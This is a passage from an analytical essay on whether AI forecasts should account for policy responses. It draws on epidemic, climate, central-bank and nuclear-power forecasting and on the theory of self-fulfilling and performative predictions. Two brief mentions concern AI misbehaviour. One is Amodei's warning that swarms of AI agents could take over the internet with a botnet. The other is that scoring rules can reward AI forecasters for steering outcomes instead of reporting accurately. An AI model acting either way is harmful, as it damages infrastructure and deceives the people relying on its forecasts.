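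The definition also leaves out some very strong policies. If the president received daily reports on a company's training run and had the power to stop it, but chose not to, the project would not count as government-led. Forecasters therefore can't use the 34% as the probability of serious government involvement of any kind.

### Technical forecasts were often worse

These results mean little until we compare them with forecasts of the technology itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters for predictions about AI and other subjects. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts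 in the field 8.6%. Their Brier scores on it are 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the 2023 workshop's worst possible result, on reporting.

Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of that contest and three standard AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Across all the subjects in the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. In late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) still found wide disagreement among experts, which accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

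The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) allows policy and research predictions to be compared under the same rules. The investor-run report makes predictions every year and grades them a year later. With half a point for partial successes, its 14 predictions on policy and geopolitics since 2018 score 54%, and its 18 on research score 64%. In the three most recent rounds, policy and geopolitics score higher, at 65% compared with 58% for research. These samples are too small to show which is easier to predict. The authors also choose what to predict, and one of their successful policy predictions was that global AI governance would make little progress. But the scores provide no evidence that policy is much harder to predict than research.

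Technical forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress, and the traders of 2024 may have overestimated how much legislation would pass. Someone who combined their forecasts would have predicted milestones too late, because they would have expected the technology to advance slowly and governments to slow it further.

### Too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that public policy should not use estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They see three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic of such an estimate. The first is to cite similar past events, but there are none. The second is to derive the number from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts, but AI has no such theory. The third is to cite the forecaster's own record, but a record on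 ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at predicting rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never answers below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. So someone can exaggerate tiny risks indefinitely without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need better grounds than such forecasts before they restrict people's freedom, but they don't object when companies and other private decision makers use these forecasts.

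Policy responses are much less rare than extinction, which weakens this part of the argument. Suppose the true chance of some kind of restriction is 15% on each question, and one forecaster says 15% while another says 30%. After about 60 independent questions, there would be a 95% chance that the first forecaster had the better score. Collecting that many independent questions about AI policy would take years, but it is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check them.

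Their other two points apply more strongly here. The past innovations used in the government-project workshop gave figures from 23% to 78%, and no theory predicts votes in Congress the way physics predicts the energy of an impact. A forecaster who gives a cap on training a 25% chance can't prove to a sceptical official that 10% would be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. A similar objection applies to the argument that policy responses are too hard to predict, because a forecaster who leaves a cap out of her best-guess date treats its probability as zero.

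In the earlier example, a milestone has a 60% chance if nobody slows AI down and a 20% chance under strict limits. Suppose a forecaster is as unsure about strict limits as the workshop's participants were about a government project, and can say only that the chance of strict limits is between 11% and 61%. Her overall forecast for the milestone is then between 36% and 56%. That range is wide, but all of it is below the 60% she gets by leaving policy out.

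The reply is weaker when the direction of the response is unknown. Suppose a government-funded race would raise the chance of the milestone to 80%. If strict limits have a 25% chance and a race has a 50% chance, the overall forecast is

0.25 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 60%,

the same as if she had ignored policy. But that happens only because a race is exactly twice as likely as strict limits in this example, and she would need a reason to believe that too.

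## Have models with a built-in response done better in other fields?

Including a policy response in an AI forecast may improve it or may only add another bad guess. The record for AI is too short to settle this. But forecasters of epidemics, climate change, interest rates and nuclear power have also had to make assumptions about how people and governments would react, and some of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

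### When people react to deaths

When COVID-19 deaths rose, people met less often and governments closed schools, so the virus spread more slowly. When deaths fell, people relaxed and infections rose again. This is damping feedback with a lag, which can produce repeated waves.

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, looked for the features that made some COVID-19 forecasts better than others. They collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly US deaths, which the teams behind 61 models had submitted to a government repository between April 2020 and March 2021. The forecasts were for 1 to 20 weeks ahead. Their benchmark was a naive forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level.

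One week ahead, the naive forecast beat every type of model on average. Eight weeks ahead, the best type had errors about 22% smaller than the naive forecast's, judging by the regressions in the supplement, *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*. These models simulated how the infection spreads, and their builders reset them to match the latest data before each forecast. Models that fitted curves or relied on machine learning had errors about 3% larger than the naive forecast's at eight weeks and 16% larger at fourteen.

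Those figures compare ways of representing the disease and don't isolate people's reactions. Most of the teams that simulated transmission in effect made fixed-policy forecasts, because they assumed that each infected person would keep infecting as many others as in recent weeks. The clearest exception was the model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose builders assumed that governments would impose restrictions once predicted deaths passed 8 per million people a day. It was among the most accurate at long range, but it also used data on travel and existing state policies, so the rule may not fully explain its accuracy.

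To test the reaction separately, Rahmandad and colleagues built a small model of their own. The rate of transmission in it is

*β* = *β*₀ × *w* / (1 + *αf*)^*γ*,

where *β*₀ is the rate when nobody is worried, *w* is the effect of the weather, and *f* is the risk of death that people perceive, which lags behind actual deaths. The settings *α* and *γ* determine how strongly people react. If *αf* is 1 and *γ* is 1, for example, people's caution halves transmission. People can also take longer to relax than they took to become alarmed.

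The researchers fitted the model separately for 53 states and territories on 46 dates, using only the data available on each date, and checked 46,116 forecasts. For forecasts more than five weeks ahead, it ranked second among all the models. A version without the reaction did significantly worse than the median of all the models' forecasts, and worse than most of the individual models. The researchers plot this gap but give no single figure for it.

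The comparison probably overstates the value of including the reaction. The model without the reaction has to use one transmission rate for the whole pandemic, adjusted only for weather, while a competent rival would estimate a new rate from recent weeks. Rahmandad and colleagues also built their model after the events, and they acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. Because waves hit many states at once, a model that got the autumn 2020 peak right could score well across the country through luck.

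Their explanation of why the naive forecast did well may be more useful for AI. Fear reduces transmission when deaths rise, and complacency increases transmission when deaths fall, so each infected person tends to infect about one other and deaths change slowly. A forecaster who predicted no change therefore allowed for the reaction without modelling it. The usual naive forecast for AI is that the trend will continue, and nobody knows whether political reactions keep AI progress near any particular speed.

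Other studies of the pandemic support the same conclusion but are weaker tests of it. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that some models based on transmission substantially overestimated the pandemic's growth, probably because people and governments reacted to worsening conditions. According to *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA*, assuming that such influences stay fixed works for forecasts about one week ahead but not four. That study used machine learning to forecast up to ten weeks ahead, so an explicit rule for people's reactions may not be the only solution.

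More recently, *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* compared models with and without changing behaviour in 20 American locations during the first wave of COVID-19. In the models with fixed behaviour, deaths fell too quickly after the peak. This tested how well the models fitted past deaths, which is easier than predicting future ones. *A follow up report validating long term predictions of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Bowie and Friston, 2024) checked predictions a year ahead for the United Kingdom. Its model allows for changes in social distancing, but it still underestimated deaths and hospital admissions by 20% in the first year, which Bowie and Friston attributed to changes in the virus.

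Only part of this success is likely to carry over to AI. Epidemic modellers could correct their estimates every week, and people could respond to deaths on the same day, without waiting for a law. Someone frightened by a new AI model can't slow the next training run by changing their own daily behaviour. AI companies can respond nearly as fast as people did in the pandemic, so the epidemic results are more relevant to company pauses than to legislation.

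### Politics inside a climate model

Most climate models take future emissions as given. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates them from a model of public opinion, policy and technology with eight kinds of feedback.

In their model, each person supports climate policy, opposes it or is neutral. People tend to adopt the opinions of those around them, and unusually warm weather can persuade some that the climate is changing. When enough people support action, governments raise the price of carbon, which cuts emissions and eventually limits warming. That loop is damping, but several reinforcing loops run alongside it. Clean technology gets cheaper as companies install more of it, people infer from a new law what their society approves of, and a policy can create industries that lobby to keep it. A policy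 can also provoke established industries to fight the next one, so the political loop can be either reinforcing or damping.

Nobody can measure most of these effects directly, so the team ran the political parts of the model 20,000 times and gave more weight to settings whose results came close to actual public opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020. They used Sweden's long experience with a high carbon price to estimate how carbon prices affect emissions. Then they ran the whole model 100,000 times to 2100 and sorted the results into five groups.

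| Group | Share of runs | Warming by the 2090s | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | 2.3 °C | Few distinctive settings |
| Aggressive action | 28% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast, and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18% | 3.0 °C | Technology stays expensive and ineffective |
| Delayed recognition | 4% | 3.1 °C | People and governments respond slowly |
| Little and late | 2% | 3.6 °C | A divided public and unresponsive governments |

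With no climate policy, the model's baseline gives 3.9 °C of warming. The settings that mattered most were how easily people persuade each other, how much they mix with those who disagree, how strongly governments favour the status quo, and how well technology cuts emissions. It also mattered whether people compared the weather with a fixed past or only with the previous eight years. If they compare it only with recent years, they get used to the warming, and an occasional cold spell can reassure those who already doubt it.

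Carbon prices are the same in the "technical challenges" group as on the modal path, but warming is 0.7 °C higher. A forecaster could therefore predict climate politics perfectly and still get the temperature wrong. AI forecasters face the same problem with caps on computing power, because researchers disagree about how much a cap would slow AI.

The team chose the ranges for 11 of the settings and, for almost all of them, gave every value in the range an equal chance. Different choices would change the shares in the table, so those shares are not odds. The team also learned little from the 2013 to 2020 data about how policy responds to opinion, which is the part an AI forecaster would most want to borrow.

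The model's accuracy won't be known for decades. Moore and colleagues compare its results with independent estimates of where existing policies and pledges lead, and call the similarity perhaps remarkable. On the modal path, fossil-fuel emissions are 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030, slightly above the independent range of 30–36 billion, and 30 billion in 2050, within the range of 23–40 billion. Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) lists newer estimates of 2.4 to 2.9 °C. These are a little above the warming on the modal path, as expected, because they hold policy at its current level while Moore and colleagues let it tighten.

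Of the four cases, this model looks most like what an AI forecaster would have to build, because it connects technology to public opinion and then to policy. It can help the forecaster decide which links to include, but it provides no evidence that including them makes a forecast more accurate.

### A worst case that became a prediction

In climate research, too, readers have mistaken a path without policy for a forecast. RCP8.5, for years the highest of the standard emissions paths, assumes very heavy use of fossil fuels. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientists and the press widely described it as "business as usual". In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading.

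Other climate scientists disagreed about how much it mattered. Michael Mann argued in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that the criticism was itself misleading. Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the change was "just not very substantive". Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), defended RCP8.5 as a tool for assessing risk up to mid-century, since it had matched total historical emissions to within 1%. But a good match with past emissions is weak evidence about emissions over the rest of the century, when policy and technology would have far longer to change them.

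In April 2026 the researchers who design the standard paths published a new set with a lower maximum. CEI's *RCP8.5*, from an American group that criticises climate regulation, quotes them as calling the old path "implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. CEI takes this as proof that RCP8.5 had misinformed costly regulations. In Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster say the path was never likely, even in a world that ignored climate change. The new highest path, in which governments roll back clean-energy policy, leads to about 3.5 °C of warming. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected.

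We can't tell from actual emissions how much of the difference from RCP8.5 came from policy. Policies helped make solar panels cheap, but panels might have become cheaper anyway, and RCP8.5 may have been too high from the start. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, by three scientists, says that nobody knows what the baseline without policy was. People will probably have the same argument if AI arrives later than the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown dates.

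Even a carefully labelled fixed-policy forecast can change a lot as policy does. In Common Dreams (2025), Niklas Höhne, whose institute helps produce the Climate Action Tracker, credits the Paris Agreement with lowering the tracker's estimate of warming under current policies from 3.6 °C in 2015 to about 2.6 °C ten years later. The 2015 figure described the policies of 2015, so it wasn't a mistake, but an investor who had used it as a prediction would have been about a degree too high by the tracker's latest estimate. Some of the change has nothing to do with policy. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) attributes the latest drop of 0.1 °C largely to a new method for projecting China's emissions.

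### Central banks forecasting themselves

Central banks have an advantage over AI forecasters because they set the policy they need to predict. A bank that forecasts inflation has to assume something about its interest rate. It can assume the rate stays constant, use the path that investors expect, or publish the path it expects to choose. AI forecasters could similarly assume that policy stays fixed, take the odds of a slowdown from a prediction market, or predict the policy response from AI progress.

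Suppose a central bank with a 2% inflation target forecasts 3.2% inflation in two years if it keeps its interest rate at 4%. That forecast gives the bank a reason to raise the rate. If it does so and inflation comes out at 2%, the forecast was off by 1.2 points but still helped the bank decide. A reader who wanted to know next year's mortgage costs would have been better off with a forecast that included the rate rise.

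Many central banks no longer assume constant interest rates in their forecasts. New Zealand's central bank has published its own expected path for rates since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. The Bank of England switched its main forecast to the path investors expect in 2004, and the European Central Bank followed in 2006. One reason was that exchange rates and bond prices, which banks feed into their forecasts, already reflect what investors think the bank will do, so combining them with a constant rate makes the forecast inconsistent. Using investors' expected path avoids this problem, but the bank may think investors are wrong. If it publishes its own path, its committee has to agree on years of future decisions, and borrowers may treat the path as a promise.

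The evidence on accuracy is disappointing. In *Interest Rate Forecasts: A Pathology* (2011), Charles Goodhart and Wen Bin Lim examined the New Zealand central bank's forecasts of interest rates and the market's forecasts for Britain. Both were excellent for the next quarter, reasonable for the one after that and useless from then on. Goodhart and Lim suggested that assuming no further change would be better beyond six months. Malte Knüppel and Guido Schultefrankenfeld compared forecasts from the Bank of England and Brazil's central bank that assumed constant interest rates with forecasts that assumed the rates markets expected. The choice of assumption made little difference to the accuracy of the banks' forecasts for inflation and growth.

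A central bank can be far wrong about its own future decisions. In mid-2011 Sweden's central bank expected its main rate to pass 3% by 2014, but in October 2014 it cut the rate to zero. Inflation was much lower than the bank had expected, so the same way of responding to inflation led to a different rate. Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and found that its forecasts had become less accurate after the pandemic, but so had those of its peers, including banks that publish forecasts of their own interest rates. He left open whether the Bank of England should start publishing them too.

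An AI forecaster can go wrong in the same way. She also has to predict other people's decisions, and she doesn't have a bank's decades of regular meetings to learn from. But the argument about consistency still applies to her. By the Lucas critique, she may be contradicting herself if she combines AI companies' actual spending plans with an assumption of no regulation.

### The reactors nobody built

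In *Nuclear Power 1973–2000* (1972), the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 280 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1985 and 1,200 in 2000. The actual figures were about 79 and 98. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. Of the roughly 250 reactors utilities had ordered by 2008, they cancelled nearly half, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978.

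Much of the shortfall in nuclear power came from unexpectedly slow growth in electricity use, although people who expect governments to restrain AI, such as Matthew Barnett, often cite nuclear power as a technology that regulation held back. For decades, Americans' use of electricity had grown by about 7% a year, and planners expected that to continue. At that rate, the country would have generated 2.41 times as much electricity in 1985 as in 1972, but it generated 1.41 times as much.

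How much of the nuclear shortfall this explains depends on how one counts. If nuclear power had kept its planned share of all electricity, slower demand alone would have reduced the 1985 figure to

280 × 1.41 / 2.41 ≈ 164 gigawatts.

That accounts for 116 of the missing 201 gigawatts, or 58%. But utilities don't tear down old plants when demand disappoints. They build fewer new ones. The country had about 15 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1972, so the commission expected 265 more. If utilities had cut these additions in proportion to the growth in demand, capacity would have reached

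15 + 265 × 0.41 / 1.41 ≈ 92 gigawatts,

and demand would account for 94% of the shortfall. Neither figure is a clean measure of demand as a cause, because higher electricity prices, which expensive reactors helped to raise, also discouraged people from using electricity.

Cost and regulation are even harder to separate. According to a 2008 Congressional Budget Office report, reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the original estimates. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff found that the real cost of building a reactor rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for a coal plant. He thought the growth of the industry was itself responsible, because more reactors meant a greater chance of an accident somewhere, which led regulators to try to make each one safer. This is the kind of damping feedback that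 the commission left out.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues give regulation a smaller role in a 2020 study of why reactors cost more than expected. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the building that encloses the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Rules can also raise soft costs when builders have to redo work or wait for an inspector, so the evidence doesn't show exactly what share of the increase regulation caused. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 can't explain why orders stopped, since utilities had placed their last one the year before.

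The nuclear forecast that left out a policy response failed badly, but including one might not have made it accurate. Someone who had predicted every safety rule but still expected demand to grow by 7% a year would have predicted far too many reactors. AI forecasters run a similar risk if they treat policy as the only thing that could break the trend, because companies also need customers and investors to pay for each larger generation of chips. AI development is much faster, though. A reactor took many years to build, so regulators had time to change its design during construction, while an AI company can finish a model before legislators hold a hearing.

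### What AI forecasters have to work with

Models with a built-in response succeeded most clearly in the pandemic, when forecasters had many repeated observations, a fairly stable response and results within weeks. Central banks also have regular data and quick results, but the events they respond to are hard to foresee, and they gain little from a built-in response when forecasting more than six months ahead.

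AI forecasters have many observations of capability, since companies release new models every few weeks, but very few of policy. Governments and leading companies have taken perhaps a dozen major steps since 2023 that could have affected the pace of development, and several of those had more than one cause. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that in their field even dozens of data points could mislead, and that reliable comparisons took thousands.

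The response to AI has also been unstable, as the reversals by the US government and Anthropic show. A death meant much the same to people in May 2020 as in November, but each new AI model can do things officials have never had to judge. A forecaster may learn little from officials' reactions to chatbots in 2023 about how they will react to agents that break into other companies' systems.

Forecasters can soon check their predictions of how a company will respond to an incident. Forecasts of binding government rules take much longer to check, and a forecast about a treaty in the 2030s is closer to the climate model, which nobody can check for decades.

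Forecasters could get more observations by treating American states and other countries as separate cases, as the epidemic modellers did with 53 states and territories. They could then estimate how much an AI incident raises the chance of a new law within a year. There would be dozens of cases, though they would not be fully independent, because legislators everywhere read about the same incidents. This would help forecasters estimate how AI progress affects policy, but not the reverse, because a few companies build the most capable models for the whole world. If a California law slowed those companies down, there would be no similar companies unaffected by the law to compare them with.

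## What happens when the forecast itself changes policy?

When a central bank publishes the interest rates it expects, borrowers may change their plans. Officials and AI companies also read AI forecasts, so the forecasts become part of the feedback loop between AI progress and policy. When people act on a forecast, they can make it false or help make it true.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. A *self-fulfilling prophecy* starts as a false belief and leads people to behave in ways that make it true. A *self-defeating prophecy* leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true, as a forecast of an AI disaster would if it frightened a government into preventing the disaster. A forecast that a rival country will soon have far more powerful AI may fulfil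 itself if it starts a race to build such AI.

### Can a published forecast still be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and, separately, Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for her own influence. If the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds continuously to the forecast, at least one possible forecast would be correct even after it was published.

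Suppose an AI disaster has a 60% chance if Congress does nothing and a 10% chance if it passes a safety law. Congress takes forecasts seriously, so the chance of the law equals *p*, the published probability of disaster. The true probability is then

0.6 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if a law doesn't pass. If a forecaster publishes 60%, she makes the law likely enough to lower the true chance of disaster to 30%. If she publishes 40%, the law has a 40% chance of passing and the disaster has a 40% chance of happening, so her forecast is correct.

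*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the general result with a drawing of a square. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the true probability, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere.

But policy often changes abruptly. Suppose Congress acts only on forecasts of 30% or more, and its action lowers the true probability of the event from 50% to 10%. Then no published forecast can be correct, because any forecast below 30% is too low and any forecast of 30% or more is too high.

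A forecaster could try to get around this by randomising. If she made many such forecasts and published 29% about half the time and 30% the rest, her average forecast and the average frequency of disaster would both be about 30%. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that randomised forecasts can pass demanding tests of this sort however abruptly people respond. He also shows that they can pass while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. In the example, every forecast is about 20 points off. Randomising also relies on averaging over many forecasts, and nobody issues hundreds of forecasts of the same disaster.

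Uncertainty about where the threshold lies helps more. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 40%, a forecast of 30% has an even chance of moving Congress. The true probability is then halfway between 50% and 10%, so the 30% forecast is correct. Forecasters are rarely sure what would make a legislature act, so the chance of action, as they see it, usually rises continuously with the forecast, though perhaps steeply, instead of jumping at one point.

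Forecasters also need to know how much people will believe them. If Congress in the first example gave the forecast half as much weight, the correct figure would be 48% instead of 40%. If Congress ignored it, the correct figure would be 60%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers knowing this a stringent requirement, and points out that a correct forecast may exist even if the forecaster can never find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

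Palacio-Vera's own model has two main types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can publish a correct forecast even when no private forecast could have been correct, because her forecast determines what everyone does.

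An AI company is a tracker if it would slow down only when it expected its rivals to do the same. A trusted forecast that the leading companies will all race, or that they will all show restraint, could therefore help to cause what it predicts. But the model has a very large number of people who each have a negligible effect, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI. These companies can watch each other directly, so they have less need for a forecast of what the others will do.

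### Revising a forecast as people react

*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction *stable* if it is the best one for the data that appear after people have reacted to it, so a forecaster who publishes a stable forecast has no reason to revise it when she sees the results.

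A forecaster can look for a stable forecast by publishing one, seeing what happens, refitting it to the new data and publishing again. In the first disaster example, a forecaster who starts at 60% would move to 30%, then 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, halving her distance from 40% each time.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting reaches a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how far outcomes shift when the prediction changes, *γ* is the least the penalty for errors curves around its minimum, and *β* limits how fast the slope of that penalty can change. For the squared error of a single probability, *β* and *γ* are equal, so refitting works if the outcome moves by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast, as in the first disaster example, where it moves by half a point.

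If people respond too strongly to a forecast, refitting can fail even when a correct forecast exists. If the uncertain threshold lies between 20% and 40%, the true probability falls two points for each point the forecast rises within that range. A forecaster who starts at 31%, just above the correct 30%, would move to 28%, then 34%, 22% and 46%, and end up switching between 10% and 50% indefinitely.

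AI forecasters do revise their dates every few months, but the theory assumes that the same prediction always produces the same reaction, and Congress won't react to a tenth warning as it did to the first. Forecasters also can't wait to see whether a disaster happens before correcting their forecast of it. The procedure is more useful before publication, when a forecaster can estimate how people would respond to her draft, adjust the draft, and then estimate the response again.

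### Why a correct forecast may not be the best one

A forecast can be stable even when the result is bad. In the first disaster example, the correct forecast leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the forecaster had published 100%, Congress would have passed the law and the chance would have been 10%. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about accuracy has a reason to exaggerate, at least until Congress notices and gives her forecasts less weight.

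There can also be several correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast in such a way that 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The expected Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so a newspaper judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives. Refitting the forecast would lead to 10% from a starting point of 55%, but to 90% from 65%.

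Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that follow a stable prediction never give a reason to change it. They distinguish *learning*, fitting the world as it is, from *steering*, pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict. A stable prediction can be less accurate than one that steers. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are close if the prediction has little influence and the penalty for errors is well behaved. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable point can be arbitrarily worse.

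Forecasts that change policy create a problem for anyone who rewards forecasters for accuracy. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on such rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption John McCarthy stated in 1956.

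Suppose a forecast that the government will fund a national AI project makes lawmakers more likely to fund one, so that the true chance is 49% plus 0.3 times the published forecast. A forecast of 70% is then correct and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the forecaster publishes 85% instead, the true chance rises to 74.5% and her expected score improves to 0.20, even though her forecast is now more than ten points too high. The outcome has become more certain, which improves her expected score by more than the error worsens it.

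Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can affect the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule can reward an incorrect forecast, even if exactly one correct forecast exists. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. The simulated worlds were simple and they were thinking partly of AI systems trained to make forecasts, so these figures don't measure how much human forecasters distort their forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no questions.

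For such questions, Oesterheld and colleagues also give a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast almost correct, as long as they know a limit on how strongly people react. But the rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can guarantee an almost correct forecast when there are three or more possible outcomes, as when a government could restrict AI, subsidise it or do neither. In a prediction market where each trader is small, however, prices end up close to a correct forecast, because no trader gains much by trying to steer events. A crowd forecast on AI policy is probably less open to such distortion than a single famous report.

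### Who reads AI forecasts, and does it change what they do?

According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read the AI forecast *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance, who mentioned it in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. Gary Marcus also noted in his critique, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, that Vance said he had read it.

Vance's attention is not evidence that the scenario changed a policy. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, says that many of its talking points have resonated in Washington, but he doesn't name a decision that it changed. Trump signed his order to remove barriers to American AI in January 2025, about ten weeks before *AI 2027* came out. Although the scenario describes the dangers of racing, it may have strengthened that policy and made a race slightly more likely. Some critics complain that readers took it as a warning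 about losing to China rather than about unsafe AI.

After Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later, Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, reacted publicly. By Marcus's account, Krishnan was angry and felt misled. The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* calls him instrumental in drafting the December 2025 executive order that limited state regulation of AI. He left at the end of June 2026, as Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported he would.

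His anger suggests that he, or at least people around him, had taken the forecast seriously. But the administration already opposed restrictions, so his anger doesn't show that he supported the December order because the dates had moved. Better evidence of influence would be a draft that officials changed after reading a forecast, or an account from the people who wrote the draft.

The episode suggests how a forecast can lose influence. Marcus took the later dates as proof that AGI was never coming in Trump's second term, and called for the country to rethink its policy. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder earlier again, to mid-2028, which is within that term. An official who stopped listening when the dates moved later would have missed this revision.

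Company leaders use forecasts to argue for policy too. In his September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He cited this risk as a reason to pace AI, and asked governments to require other leading companies to accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do.

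If governments and companies do as Amodei asks, his warning may prevent what it predicts. If no such swarm has appeared by September 2027, he could say that pacing worked, while his critics could say that the danger was never real.

The White House accord followed his essay within weeks and also included outside checks on companies, but the summer's incidents could have led to both. Anthropic more clearly acted on the forecast when it decided in November to delay its next model. That is weak evidence that forecasts persuade governments, though, because the forecaster runs the company.

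### Forecasts as advertising

Marcus calls *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks these companies want people to believe that AGI is imminent so they can raise huge amounts of money, and that alarming stories from outsiders give more power to the companies racing hardest. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings and support for regulation have led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the company being regulated.

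If forecasts of powerful AI attract investment, they partly fulfil themselves. Investors pay for more chips when they expect powerful AI soon, and more chips bring it sooner. Merton noted that the author of a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite what happened as proof that he was right. An AI forecaster whose dates come true after heavy investment could do the same, even if progress would have been much slower without that investment. But most of this investment probably depends on what companies can already sell, and nobody has measured how much of it depends on forecasts.

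Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. Outsiders can't easily check this, and pacing would hold back Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic. Kokotajlo's group can give a better answer, because it doesn't sell AI and has moved its dates in both directions. A group that only wanted to alarm people would have had little reason to postpone its best-known prediction and annoy the White House. This isn't decisive either, since a forecaster who wants lasting influence has to protect her credibility, which clinging to a failed date would damage.

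The group is open about wanting to affect policy. In *daniel kokotaljo*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Sun discusses scenarios as a method for both seeking the truth and advocacy. These aims can conflict, because adding vivid detail makes a scenario more persuasive but less likely to unfold exactly as described.

The group published its recommendations separately from its prediction, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as what the group thinks should happen, and Lawfare introduces it as a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence. Readers who see only the title could still mistake 2040, the year superintelligence arrives in the plan, for the group's prediction.

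Sceptical forecasts can affect policy as well. If officials believe AGI is decades away, they may delay preparing for it, and investors who believe the same may buy fewer chips. A forecaster's motives are a reason to check her evidence more carefully, but they don't show whether her dates are too early or too late.

### What a forecaster can do

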